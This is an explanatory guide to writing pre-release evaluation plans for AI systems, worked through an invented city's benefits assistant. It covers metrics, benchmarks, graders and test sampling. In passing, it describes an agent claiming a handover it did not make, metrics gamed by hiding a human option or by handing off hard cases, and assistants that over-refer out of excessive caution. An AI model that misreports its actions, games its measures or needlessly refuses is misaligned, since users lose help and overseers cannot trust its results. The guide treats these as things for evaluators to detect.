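# Designing an evaluation strategy for an AI system: what to measure, on which data, and who signs off the results

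## What an evaluation strategy is and what goes into it

An evaluation strategy for an AI system is a written plan in which an organisation sets out, before release, what it will measure, which test cases it will use, what result will count as good enough, and who decides. Its purpose is to help the organisation decide whether to release a specific version of the system to a specific group of users. Results from an earlier version or a different group of users can inform that decision but are not enough to settle it.

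The word "evaluation" is also used more broadly. Researchers evaluate AI to compare products, and governments evaluate it for dangerous capabilities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, distinguishes several related terms in its *Outline* (2025) for a future international standard. It uses "evaluation" as the general term for finding out, by a documented method, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one such method, with a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Verification compares a product with the specification its builders worked from, while validation compares it with the needs of a particular use. A release decision is mostly a matter of validation, and NIST points out that nobody can validate a system without knowing its use, its context and the organisation's requirements.

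In an invented example, a city wants an AI assistant to answer questions about welfare benefits. The assistant will take 50,000 enquiries a month, and each falls into exactly one of four groups.

| Group | Share of enquiries | Enquiries a month |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 35,000 |
| Disputed claims | 20% | 10,000 |
| Not in English | 8% | 4,000 |
| People in crisis | 2% | 1,000 |

People now phone the invented city's staff, and auditors found that 88% of the staff's answers were right. (This example treats the figure as exact, though a real audit would have a margin of error.) On 50,000 enquiries a month, that makes 6,000 wrong answers, so the assistant can be far from perfect and still be an improvement. But higher overall accuracy is not enough. An assistant that answered every routine and disputed enquiry correctly would be right 90% of the time, two points more than the staff, even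 if it failed all 4,000 enquiries in other languages and all 1,000 from people in crisis.

### Why a benchmark score does not settle the question

A model is the trained component that produces the outputs. An AI system is the whole product, which includes the model and its instructions, data sources, tools and filters. The invented city would probably buy access to a model from a large developer and build the rest, which might include a searchable copy of the benefit rules, a tool for looking up the status of a claim, and a filter that passes people in crisis to a human. Any of these parts can cause a wrong answer. For example, if the copy of the rules is a year old, a better model won't fix answers based on outdated rules.

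The knowledge needed to judge such a product is usually split between two organisations. According to NIST, a model's developer understands the model but rarely knows how resellers and service providers will use it, while the organisation using the product knows its own requirements but lacks the technical insight. Evaluators also cannot always test the parts separately and combine the results, as engineers often do with ordinary software, because models behave unpredictably inside a larger product and people treat the product differently in real life than in a trial.

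A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed way of scoring them. Suppose the model behind the city's assistant has an excellent score on a public benchmark of legal questions. The city has then learned something about the model, but nothing about its own copy of the rules or its filter. It also has no particular reason to think the benchmark's questions resemble the ones its residents ask.

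The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a guide to testing products built on large language models (LLMs), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. It recommends public benchmarks as a way to save work and compare similar products, provided that the benchmark is well designed and represents the organisation's own context. For two of the five risks in the guide, biased decisions and leaks of sensitive data, IMDA lists no public benchmark. What counts as a leak depends on which records the product can reach, and the designer of a general benchmark cannot know that.

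Systems trained on a benchmark's contents, or only on its format, may score higher than they would on unseen material, according to *Best Practice*, a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government bodies that test AI). The guide also warns of "saturated" benchmarks, on which the best models all score too high for the results to distinguish them.

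Even a clean and relevant benchmark normally yields an average, which leaves out much of what a release decision depends on. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The tests ran each task five times and covered twelve measures of reliability. Agents frequently succeeded on one run and failed on another, with the same task and conditions. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only marginally. Those models are now a year or more old, and the trend may not hold for current ones, but the distinction between accuracy and reliability still applies. If an assistant always fails on the same tenth of enquiries, the city can send those to its staff, which it can't do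 if the failing tenth changes every day. Accuracy also doesn't reflect how serious a failure is, since a badly formatted answer and an unauthorised purchase each count as one failure.

Benchmarks still have a limited use in screening models. If a model scores poorly on a benchmark close to the task, a team can drop it early with little effort. The International Network recommends automated tests as a baseline or a screening tool alongside human review. The invented city could sensibly pick its model that way, but it would still have to test the assistant itself.

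### The terms

Giving correct advice is a construct, the quality that the city wants to know about. The city cannot measure a construct directly, so it needs a metric, a number calculated from test results to stand for the construct. An obvious choice is the share of test enquiries that the assistant answers correctly, but this metric can differ from the construct. For example, an answer may be correct in every sentence and still omit the deadline for an appeal. Whether it counts as correct advice depends on how the city has defined the construct. The network advises evaluators to write that definition precisely and in advance, partly because it limits what they may claim from the results.

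A person, a program or another model grades each output, and the grader's mistakes end up in the metric. The Princeton researchers used a customer service benchmark whose answer key contained errors. The faulty key marked some confident, correct solutions as wrong, which made the agents look overconfident. When the researchers kept only the tasks with verified answers, the agents' scores for predicting their own failures rose in almost every case.

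Test cases belong in two separate sets. The team may look at the development set and tune the system against it. Developers never see the locked test set, which is used only for the release decision. The lock is needed because, after a team has spent three months repairing failures on particular enquiries, the system will do well on those enquiries, and its score on them is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones.

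A pass mark, which many sources call a "threshold", is the value that a metric must reach. A decision rule states which combinations of results lead to release, limited release or no release. A strategy needs a decision rule as well as pass marks because results tend to be mixed. For example, the invented assistant might clear its pass mark overall but miss it for enquiries that are not in English. The city could then release it, hold it back, or release it in English only. Without a decision rule, somebody has to choose between these options after seeing the results, with a launch date approaching.

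### The parts of a plan

A complete plan has ten parts.

- Purpose and claim: the decision at stake, and the sentence the organisation hopes to be able to defend, such as "the assistant gives correct advice at least as often as the phone staff".
- System version: the exact model, instructions, data sources, tools and filters under test.
- Measures: each construct, and the metric that stands for it.
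- Test cases: the sampling frame (the list or record of real use from which the team draws cases), the user groups that it samples and reports separately, and the division into development set and locked test set.
- Grading: who or what scores the outputs, by which written rules, and how the team checks the grader.
- Sample size: the number of cases in each user group, and the uncertainty that this number leaves.
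- Pass marks: the value for each metric, plus any hard gate, a failure so serious that one confirmed case stops release until the team has fixed it and retested.
- Decision rule: what follows from each combination of results.
- Responsibilities: who runs the tests, who may open the locked test set, and who gives the sign-off, a named person's recorded acceptance of the results and of the risk that remains.
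- Deviations: how the team records any departure from the fixed plan, with its date and reason.

The claim comes first because the other parts depend on it. If the invented city wants to claim that its assistant does at least as well as the phone staff, its graders have to mark the assistant by the same rules the auditors used for the staff, and the test enquiries have to resemble those the staff receive. A different claim, such as that the assistant never gives dangerous advice to a person in crisis, would require different cases, including many more from the smallest group.

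The system version is the part of the strategy most likely to go out of date, because a supplier can replace a model, or an official can edit the rules page, without the evaluation team hearing of it. NIST treats evaluation results as time-bound in general, and regards the problem as worse for AI because both the systems and their surroundings change.

All ten parts need a date. Prespecification means fixing the plan, with a date that others can check, before anybody sees the results.

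### Where such plans come from

Plans of this kind are much older than chatbots. NIST has run public evaluations of speech technology since the 1980s. For its speaker recognition evaluations, which began in 1996, it publishes a plan with the task, scoring formula and rules, and gives participants test recordings without the answers. It now evaluates generative AI as well. In the pilot of its ARIA programme, NIST (2025) tested whole "applications", meaning AI-based systems that it could reach through a programming interface, so it was testing something closer to a product than to a bare model.

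In July 2026 NIST extended the practice of withholding data with its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that developers can volunteer their models for testing on data they cannot see. The programme starts with quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. NIST has cautioned that scores on this small collection do not predict performance across all real uses, and that publishing a result is not a government endorsement. More generally, withholding data addresses the problem of models having already seen the questions, but it does not make the questions relevant to a particular city.

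The formal test plan comes from software engineering. The American standard IEEE 829, from 1983, already covered the items under test, the features to be left untested, the pass and fail criteria, the responsibilities and the approvals. NIST modelled its outline partly on a newer international standard for software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1. A conventional test of a calculation passes or fails and gives the same result every time. This does not carry over well to AI systems, where the tester estimates a success rate, so the plan has a separate line for sample size.

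Medicine contributed the practice of putting a dated study plan on public record. Researchers who run a clinical trial enter its main outcome and planned size in a public register before they enrol patients. Leading medical journals have made this a condition of publication since 2005, in part to stop researchers from changing the outcome after seeing the data.

### The guidance of 2026 and its status

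An organisation writing a plan can draw on several official guides. All are voluntary, and three of them, all from NIST, are still drafts.

The best known is NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft has three parts: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, and concedes that they cannot meet every objective. The list of updates that NIST keeps for the responsible centre contained no final version in early December 2026. That centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards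 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its newest draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) put out for comment on 24 November, concerns uplift, the question of how far AI improves what people can do compared with the means they already have. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

NIST AI 200-2, a draft from August 2026, is closer to an evaluation strategy. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Comments closed on 6 October 2026, and this draft too appears to have no final version yet. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, the risk consultant Marks (2026) lists the method's four stages as articulate and organize, define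 and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. Marks welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests, arguing that organisations become good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. That seems correct, but the method's flexibility also allows an organisation to design a test that it will pass.

IMDA published version 1.0 of its Starter Kit in January 2026, drawing on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications. It is probably the most useful of these documents for the invented city, because it deals with finished products just before release. The Starter Kit divides the work into first identifying the risks and setting pass marks, then testing, then assessing the results, and it gives practical advice on test sets and pass marks. It sets no single baseline for all products, because a tool for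 medical diagnosis needs a different level of accuracy from one for general enquiries. Each organisation has to set its own.

The International Network's *Best Practice* document dates from July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. The guide builds on the AI 800-2 draft and is meant for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests on models. It covers constructs and grading well, but it doesn't explain how to build new tests or interpret the results, and the invented city would need help with both.

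British public bodies have a cross-government framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, which was online by November 2025. It covers the whole life of a system, from first planning to monitoring after release. Teams record target values for their main metrics at the planning stage, and senior responsible owners and governance boards make the "go/no-go decisions". Departments may adapt the framework, which is explicitly not a rigid standard. It uses "testing" for the whole system and "evaluation" for the model inside it, whereas NIST treats testing as one of several evaluation methods.

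The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is law. Its high-risk rules apply to AI used in certain sensitive areas, such as recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. They must also test the systems before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance, which comes close to a legal duty to have an evaluation strategy.

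The rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for the sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *digital omnibus on ai*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt. If the invented city were in the EU, whether its assistant counted as a sensitive use would depend on what the assistant does. The list of sensitive uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether a person is eligible for essential benefits. An assistant that only explains the benefit rules probably doesn't fit that description, but one that tells residents whether they qualify is close enough that the city should take legal advice before it writes the plan.

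## Deciding what to measure and how to grade it

### From uses and harms to a short list

An evaluation should measure what could go wrong when people use the AI system for its expected tasks. IMDA recommends listing the common usage scenarios, checking which risks apply to each, and deciding which of those risks are material. Its worked example is a medical chatbot that only an organisation's own staff can use. When the chatbot summarises a patient's history, it may omit a condition or invent one. When it gives triage advice, it may misread the symptoms or systematically recommend a lower level of care for some groups of patients. Leaks and malicious prompts are less of a concern because outsiders have no access. Without this analysis, "inaccuracy" is too vague to test, because an omitted condition and a wrong treatment need different test cases.

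IMDA counts a risk as material if a bad output could cause legal or reputational trouble, or affect people's safety or life opportunities. Teams that want finer ratings can rate severity and likelihood separately. Severity is higher when the people affected are vulnerable, when the system faces the public, when a failure could spread to connected systems, and when the topic is one such as suicide, abuse or a medical emergency. Likelihood is higher when nobody reviews the outputs or there are too many to review properly, and when users can type whatever they like. It also rises when developers have trained the model further on their own data, which can weaken its built-in safeguards.

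By these criteria, the invented city's assistant is risky. It would answer 50,000 free-text enquiries a month from the public, and no staff would read the answers before residents do. A first list for the city might look like this.

| Usage scenario | What can go wrong | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident asks how a benefit works | The answer gives an outdated rule | Medium | Medium |
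| A resident disputes a decision | The answer omits the appeal deadline | High | Medium |
| A resident writes in another language | The answer garbles a condition of the benefit | High | Medium |
| A resident has no money for food, or mentions suicide | The answer delays urgent help | Very high | Low if the filter works |

The ratings are judgements, and the last one depends on a safeguard. Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), in its guide *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), asks evaluators to consider which risks emerge if the safeguards fail. In the invented city, a filter should pass people in crisis to a human, so the model should rarely answer them. If the filter misses a message, however, the model has to handle the most difficult kind of enquiry on its own. Prioritising risks by severity multiplied by likelihood, as some teams do, would be a mistake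 here because it can put a rare and terrible failure below a frequent nuisance.

IMDA describes two ways to draw up the list of risks. In "structured down-selection", a team starts from a comprehensive risk framework, often one mapped to regulations, and rates each entry for its own use case. The British framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* would give the invented city 21 quality attributes to start from, including fairness, security and portability. In the "bottom-up" route, the team starts from what matters to the organisation and the people affected, and leaves the frameworks aside at first. The first route gives more reassurance when the stakes are high. IMDA considers the second faster and more pragmatic, but warns that the team may have to justify its choices afterwards.

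The two routes also tend to miss different things. A general framework has an entry for accuracy but not for appeal deadlines, which the city would hear about from welfare advisers and its own phone staff. But neither group is likely to bring up malicious prompts, which are on every general list. IMDA says that teams can combine the routes, and the invented city should probably work bottom-up first and then check the result against a full list.

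Either way, the team will have more risks than it can measure well. Every measure needs its own test cases, grader and pass mark, and adding measures makes conflicting results more likely. The team can handle some risks outside the evaluation. For example, the invented city can largely prevent leaks of claim records by letting the lookup tool open only the logged-in resident's record, and ordinary software tests can confirm that this restriction works. IMDA still advises a small test for risks that a team considers immaterial.

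For each remaining risk, the team names the construct and then looks for a metric. For example, the invented city addresses the risk of an omitted appeal deadline through the construct "correct advice", which it defines to include any deadline the resident has to meet. The metric is the share of test answers that graders mark as correct under that definition.

### Construct validity

A metric has construct validity to the extent that its value is evidence about the construct it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things like personality, which no test can observe directly, and they have several ways of checking it. These include checking whether the test cases cover every important aspect of the construct, whether the score predicts performance in real use, and whether it correlates more strongly with other measures of the same construct than with measures of different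 ones.

BBQ, a public benchmark for social bias, shows how a plausible metric can fail such a check. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, but it might also just be bad at reasoning, so low accuracy on such questions doesn't necessarily mean that a model is biased.

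In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing how each benchmark ranked the models. If BBQ accuracy measured bias, its ranking should have resembled those of the other bias benchmarks. Instead, its average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer who improves a model's reasoning could therefore raise its BBQ accuracy and wrongly report that the model has become less biased. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

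The other bias benchmarks don't agree well with one another either, which weakens the statistical evidence. Desai and colleagues point out that this may be because bias has several dimensions, not because the benchmarks are bad. But reading BBQ's questions raises the same suspicion about it as the statistics do, and takes an afternoon instead of requiring results from 53 models.

The invented city could make a similar mistake with its own data. Suppose the supplier proposes to measure success by the share of enquiries that end without a transfer to staff. This share is easy to get from the logs, but it can be high even when the assistant isn't solving residents' problems. It counts a resident who leaves happily with the wrong deadline as a success, along with a person in crisis who gives up. The supplier could also raise it by hiding the button that calls a human. Carro, Mester and colleagues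 (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who confuse the criterion with the metric lose the ability to judge whether the metric is appropriate. A simple precaution is to look for cases in which the metric would be high but the construct it is meant to measure would be low.

Published benchmarks often lack this groundwork. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used 29 expert reviewers to assess 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They selected the benchmarks from 46,114 articles through a keyword search, an automated screen and a manual check.

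- 78.2% of the articles defined what the benchmark measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark was valid.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It also relied heavily on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers read the same article, in a sample of 46, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore imprecise, but only very large errors could make the overall picture a good one. An organisation that borrows a benchmark should expect to have to check for itself whether the benchmark measures what it claims to.

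The format of a test also affects what it measures. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models alike, and that sharing a format had about twice the effect of measuring the same concept. For example, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests and not with the free-text refusal benchmarks. So if the invented city tested its assistant with multiple-choice questions on benefit law, it might learn little about the free-text answers residents will get.

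### Outputs, steps, components and consequences

A release decision rests mainly on output testing, which judges what a user would see without examining how the system produced it. In component testing, the tester runs one part alone, such as the search tool that fetches the benefit rules, or removes a part to see what changes. According to IMDA, this is useful even when the outputs look fine, because an assistant can give the right answer after fetching irrelevant documents. The model may have remembered the rule from its training, in which case the answer will be wrong as soon as the rule changes. Component results help a team find and repair faults, but they can't replace output results, since residents see only the answer.

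An agent takes several steps to reach a result, so the tester can grade the steps as well as the result. Singapore AISI recommends checking the exact sequence of actions when an agent has a fixed workflow. That check would be misleading for more open-ended agents, since there may be several good routes to the same goal. For these agents, it makes more sense to check milestones and the final state, such as whether the right file has changed, whichever tool the agent used.

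Singapore AISI also recommends checking whether an agent did what it claims to have done. For example, the invented assistant may tell a resident that it has passed the case to a member of staff. The tester should check that the case is in the staff queue rather than rely on the message.

The invented city ultimately cares about whether residents get the money they are entitled to and meet their deadlines. Measures of these outcomes are the most valid and the hardest to obtain. Carro and colleagues class them as impact evaluations, which typically involve human subjects and treat the AI system's help as an intervention whose effect is to be estimated. That requires trials, and even then a resident may miss a deadline for reasons unrelated to the advice. Output measures are a reasonable substitute as long as the plan names the outcome each one stands for.

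### Reliability as well as accuracy

The Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's draft make their full argument in a conference paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means the system behaves the same way when given the same task again. Robustness means it still performs well when conditions change, including when a request is reworded. Predictability means its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, concerns how often the system breaks its operating rules and how bad the consequences are.

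Their measure of consistency can be calculated by hand. The tester runs each task several times, takes the share of runs that succeed, *p*, and calculates (2*p* − 1)². The result is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The final score is the average over all tasks.

Two assistants can both be right 90% of the time but differ in consistency. One that always fails on the same tenth of enquiries scores 1 for consistency. One that has a 90% chance of success on every enquiry scores 0.8², or 0.64, over many runs.

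The paper updates the tests that the group reported to NIST and now covers 15 models released up to mid-2026. One of its two benchmarks has 165 general assistant tasks. The other simulates customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks with verified answers. Reliability was still improving slowly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. The newer models were better at judging how confident to be, and they broke fewer rules. They handled technical faults well, but many still had trouble when the instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

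This evidence is narrow because it comes from two benchmarks, which represent few of the tasks that agents do, and a single agent design for each. Another model graded the safety results, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective.

A separate measure of reliability becomes largely redundant only when accuracy is very high. A system with a 99% chance of success on every enquiry scores 0.96 for consistency, which leaves little to improve. But the staff of the invented city are right 88% of the time, and an assistant at around that level could be consistent or erratic.

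Reliability matters more when no person checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be tolerable when an agent assists a person, but not when it works alone. The invented assistant would work alone, so the city should run each test enquiry several times and in several wordings.

The plan then has to state how it combines the runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that this choice affects what the evaluator is measuring. If the assistant has a 90% chance of answering an enquiry correctly, it will almost certainly do so at least once in five runs, but it has only a 59% chance of doing so in all five. The average is the right figure for correct advice, because a resident normally asks once. For people in crisis, the example city should look at the worst run.

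### Rules, people and model graders

Somebody or something has to decide whether each answer is right. A rule, meaning a fixed check in software, costs little to run and always grades the same answer the same way. It works for facts with one correct form, such as a phone number, but works badly for anything people can phrase in different ways. For example, a rule that looks for "14 days" will reject an answer that says "two weeks".

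Singapore AISI considers human experts the most reliable graders, but they are slow and expensive. They are the right choice when a judgement is difficult and an error would be serious, such as when deciding whether advice to a suicidal person was harmful.

A model grader is a language model that scores outputs against written criteria. It has become common because it can handle large quantities of free text. IMDA lists its faults as inconsistent verdicts from one run to the next, a preference for longer answers, and possible weaknesses shared with the system under test. Carro and colleagues add that the grader should ideally come from a different model family than that system, because models tend to score their own kind of output higher. Training a grader for one task makes it more consistent but costs more, and the grader may be of little use for anything else.

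Most plans will mix the three. Graders need narrow, written criteria. The invented city could ask whether an answer states the rule correctly, whether the rule applies to this resident, and whether every deadline is included, rather than whether the answer is "good". The team should draft these questions using the development set, because grading criteria tend to change once people have read some outputs.

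The International Network also warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily. A team that wants to know whether residents understand the advice might end up measuring its reading level instead. The network therefore advises evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate, and to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

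### Checking a model grader and correcting its score

To check a model grader, experts grade a random sample of the system's answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The team then calculates the share of right answers that the grader passed and the share of wrong answers that it passed. The overall rate of agreement isn't enough, because if 90% of the answers are right, a grader that passes everything will agree with the experts 90% of the time while detecting no errors.

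With the two figures, the team can correct the grader's score. The observed pass rate has two parts, right answers that the grader passed and wrong answers that it passed by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × share of right answers passed + (1 − true rate) × share of wrong answers passed

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − share of wrong answers passed) / (share of right answers passed − share of wrong answers passed)

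Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

Take a grader that passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

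| True rate | From right answers | From wrong answers | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 2.0% | 87.5% |
| 88% | 83.6% | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 4.0% | 80.0% |
| 70% | 66.5% | 6.0% | 72.5% |

For the first row, the correction gives (0.875 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.90, which is the true rate. With these error rates, the grader underestimates systems whose true rate is above 80% and overestimates those below it. It also shrinks the differences between systems, so a real gap of 20 points between systems at 90% and 70% appears as 15 points.

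The second row matters most to the invented city because its staff are 88% accurate. An equally accurate assistant would score 86% with this grader, so if the city compared the two numbers directly, it would wrongly conclude that the assistant was worse.

The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty, because the grader's error rates are estimated from a sample. Suppose experts grade a random 200 answers from a system that is right 90% of the time, and the grader scores an unlimited number of others. The corrected rate then has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. Using only the 200 expert verdicts would give a margin of about 4.2 points, so the grader doesn't make the overall figure more precise here.

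A related method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the same data. It starts from the experts' result on the sample and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's pass rate on all answers and its pass rate on the sample, weighted to keep the error small. With the same 200 answers, the margin would be about 3 points. But Lee and colleagues show that the method can be biased if the sample differs from the test answers, for instance in how many are right. The Rogan–Gladen formula remains valid despite such a difference if the grader's two error rates stay the same.

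The shares of right and wrong answers that a grader passes may differ from one model to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two small models answer biology questions and a larger model grade the answers. The formula's denominator, the gap between those two shares, was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven. A comparison that relied on one shared check of the grader favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

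Fiedler advises checking the grader separately on each model before sharing anything between them. By the same reasoning, the invented city should check its grader separately on each user group, because a grader that works on routine English enquiries may not work as well on answers in other languages.

The experts make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that checking a grader against imperfect human labels measures its agreement with the humans, not its correctness, and that the humans' errors carry through into the corrected score. A further correction exists, but it requires knowing the human error rates and assumes that, for answers of the same true quality, the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the humans'. That assumption seems doubtful, since the same obscure rule could easily mislead both. A more practical safeguard is to have two experts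 grade each sampled answer independently and a third settle any disagreements.

### The three measures for the invented city

The invented city ends up with three main measures.

| Measure | Construct | Metric | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | The advice is right for this resident and includes every deadline | Share of answers that are correct, overall and in each user group | Model grader, which experts check in each group |
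| Harmful advice to people in crisis | The answer could delay help or make the situation worse | Number and share of crisis enquiries with a harmful answer in any run | Experts, who read every answer |
| Correct handover to staff | Residents who need a person reach one, and others are not sent to staff needlessly | Share of necessary handovers made, and share of other enquiries handed over | A rule that checks the staff queue against experts' prior decisions |

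Harmful advice needs its own measure because people in crisis send only 2% of enquiries, so harmful answers to them would barely change the overall figure.

It also needs human graders. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers to people in crisis are harmful, and the grader from the worked example looks for them with the same error rates. It would catch eight, miss two, and flag about 50 harmless answers. Experts would have to read the flagged answers anyway, and the two the grader missed could be the worst. The plan also has to state how a single confirmed case would affect the release, which is a question of pass marks and hard gates.

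Handover needs two measures, the share of people in crisis the assistant fails to pass to staff and the share of routine enquiries it passes on needlessly, because the easiest way to improve one is to make the other much worse. An assistant that sends everybody to staff never misses a person in crisis, but it is useless. Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off in public benchmarks, where models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of excessive caution. If the invented assistant needlessly passed on 10% of routine enquiries, staff would get 3,500 extra cases a month.

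Handovers can distort the first measure as well. If the city leaves handed-over enquiries out of the count for correct advice, handing over every difficult enquiry can raise the assistant's score. The plan should therefore specify in advance how handed-over enquiries count, and the city should report the share of enquiries handed over next to the share answered correctly.

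## Choosing test cases that represent the users

The invented city's three measures are all shares of enquiries, so their values depend on which enquiries the city tests. If an assistant is right on 94% of routine questions and 70% of questions from people in crisis, its overall score could be anywhere between those figures, depending on the mix. Choosing the mix properly takes eight steps.

1. Define who will use the AI system, and for what.
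2. Find a sampling frame.
3. Divide it into user groups.
4. Draw cases at random within each group.
5. Label each case with the right answer.
6. Remove personal data.
7. Check for overlap with the data that went into training or tuning the system.
8. Lock the set.

### Users and sampling frames

The definition in the first step should cover the people who will use the system after release, who may not be the people who use the present service. The invented city expects residents to ask about their own benefits, but relatives and charity workers will probably write on residents' behalf, and some people who would never phone an office might type a question at midnight. The team should also list topics that are out of scope, such as tax, because residents will ask about them anyway.

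No single record covers all these people. The usual sampling frames have different gaps.

| Frame | What it offers | Who or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of an earlier version | Real messages to a similar product | People who gave up on that version, and questions that users learned not to ask it |
| Records of the service being replaced | Real needs, including rare ones | People who never got through or never tried, and the way people type to a machine |
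| A pilot | Real messages to the new system | People who did not volunteer, and enquiries that come at other times of year |
| Published conversation collections | The way people write to chatbots | Most of the local population, and questions about local rules |
| Expert-written cases | Rare and dangerous situations | Anything the experts did not think of, and natural wording |
| Synthetic cases | Many variations at low cost | Needs that do not appear in the source material |

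The invented city has no earlier version of the system, so its phone records are the best place to start. Some evidence suggests that questions put to people can stand in for questions put to a machine. In *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) compared climate questions put to chatbots with questions in four Reddit forums and found them very similar in topic, in what the person wanted, and in the form of answer they called for. But unlike Reddit users, callers speak rather than type, and staff prompt them for missing details, so a call transcript may be clearer than the message the same person would have written.

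The phone records also omit people who hung up in the queue, cannot use a phone because they are deaf, work during opening hours, or do not know that they could claim. A chat assistant might reach some of these people for the first time, so the records are weakest for the users it could add. The city cannot sample people who left no record, but it can count abandoned calls to see how large the gap might be, ask charities and interpreters which questions they get, and pay people from the missing groups to write down what they would ask. The last method has a precedent in one of the four sources for *WildSEEK* (2026), a test set of real information-seeking queries. About 1,000 people, whom researchers had grouped by socioeconomic status, each donated up to ten of their own prompts, for a total of 6,482 queries.

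### How published material differs from real use

If the city downloads a public dataset instead of doing this work, its test cases could fail to represent its users. WildChat, for example, contains more than a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access and agreed to publication. Its users are anonymous, so nobody knows how well they represent the public, although *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes it as probably the best public dataset of its kind. Users reached it through Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, which *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) identifies as a likely source of bias towards people interested in technology.

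*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares a later version of WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users of each, creative writing accounted for 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, and programming for 14.5% and 5.1%. Travel, a more everyday subject, accounted for 0.6% in WildChat and 3.2% in Copilot. Overall, WildChat's mix of topics resembled that of Copilot's heavy users more than that of its occasional users. Most residents with a question about a benefit are presumably occasional users.

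Such collections still show how untidy real messages are. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model labelled more than 75% of 500 WildChat queries as underspecified, meaning that they lacked the detail needed for a concrete answer. So the invented city should expect messages like "can I still appeal?" with no date and no mention of which decision. If a tester adds the missing facts, the test no longer shows whether the assistant asks for them.

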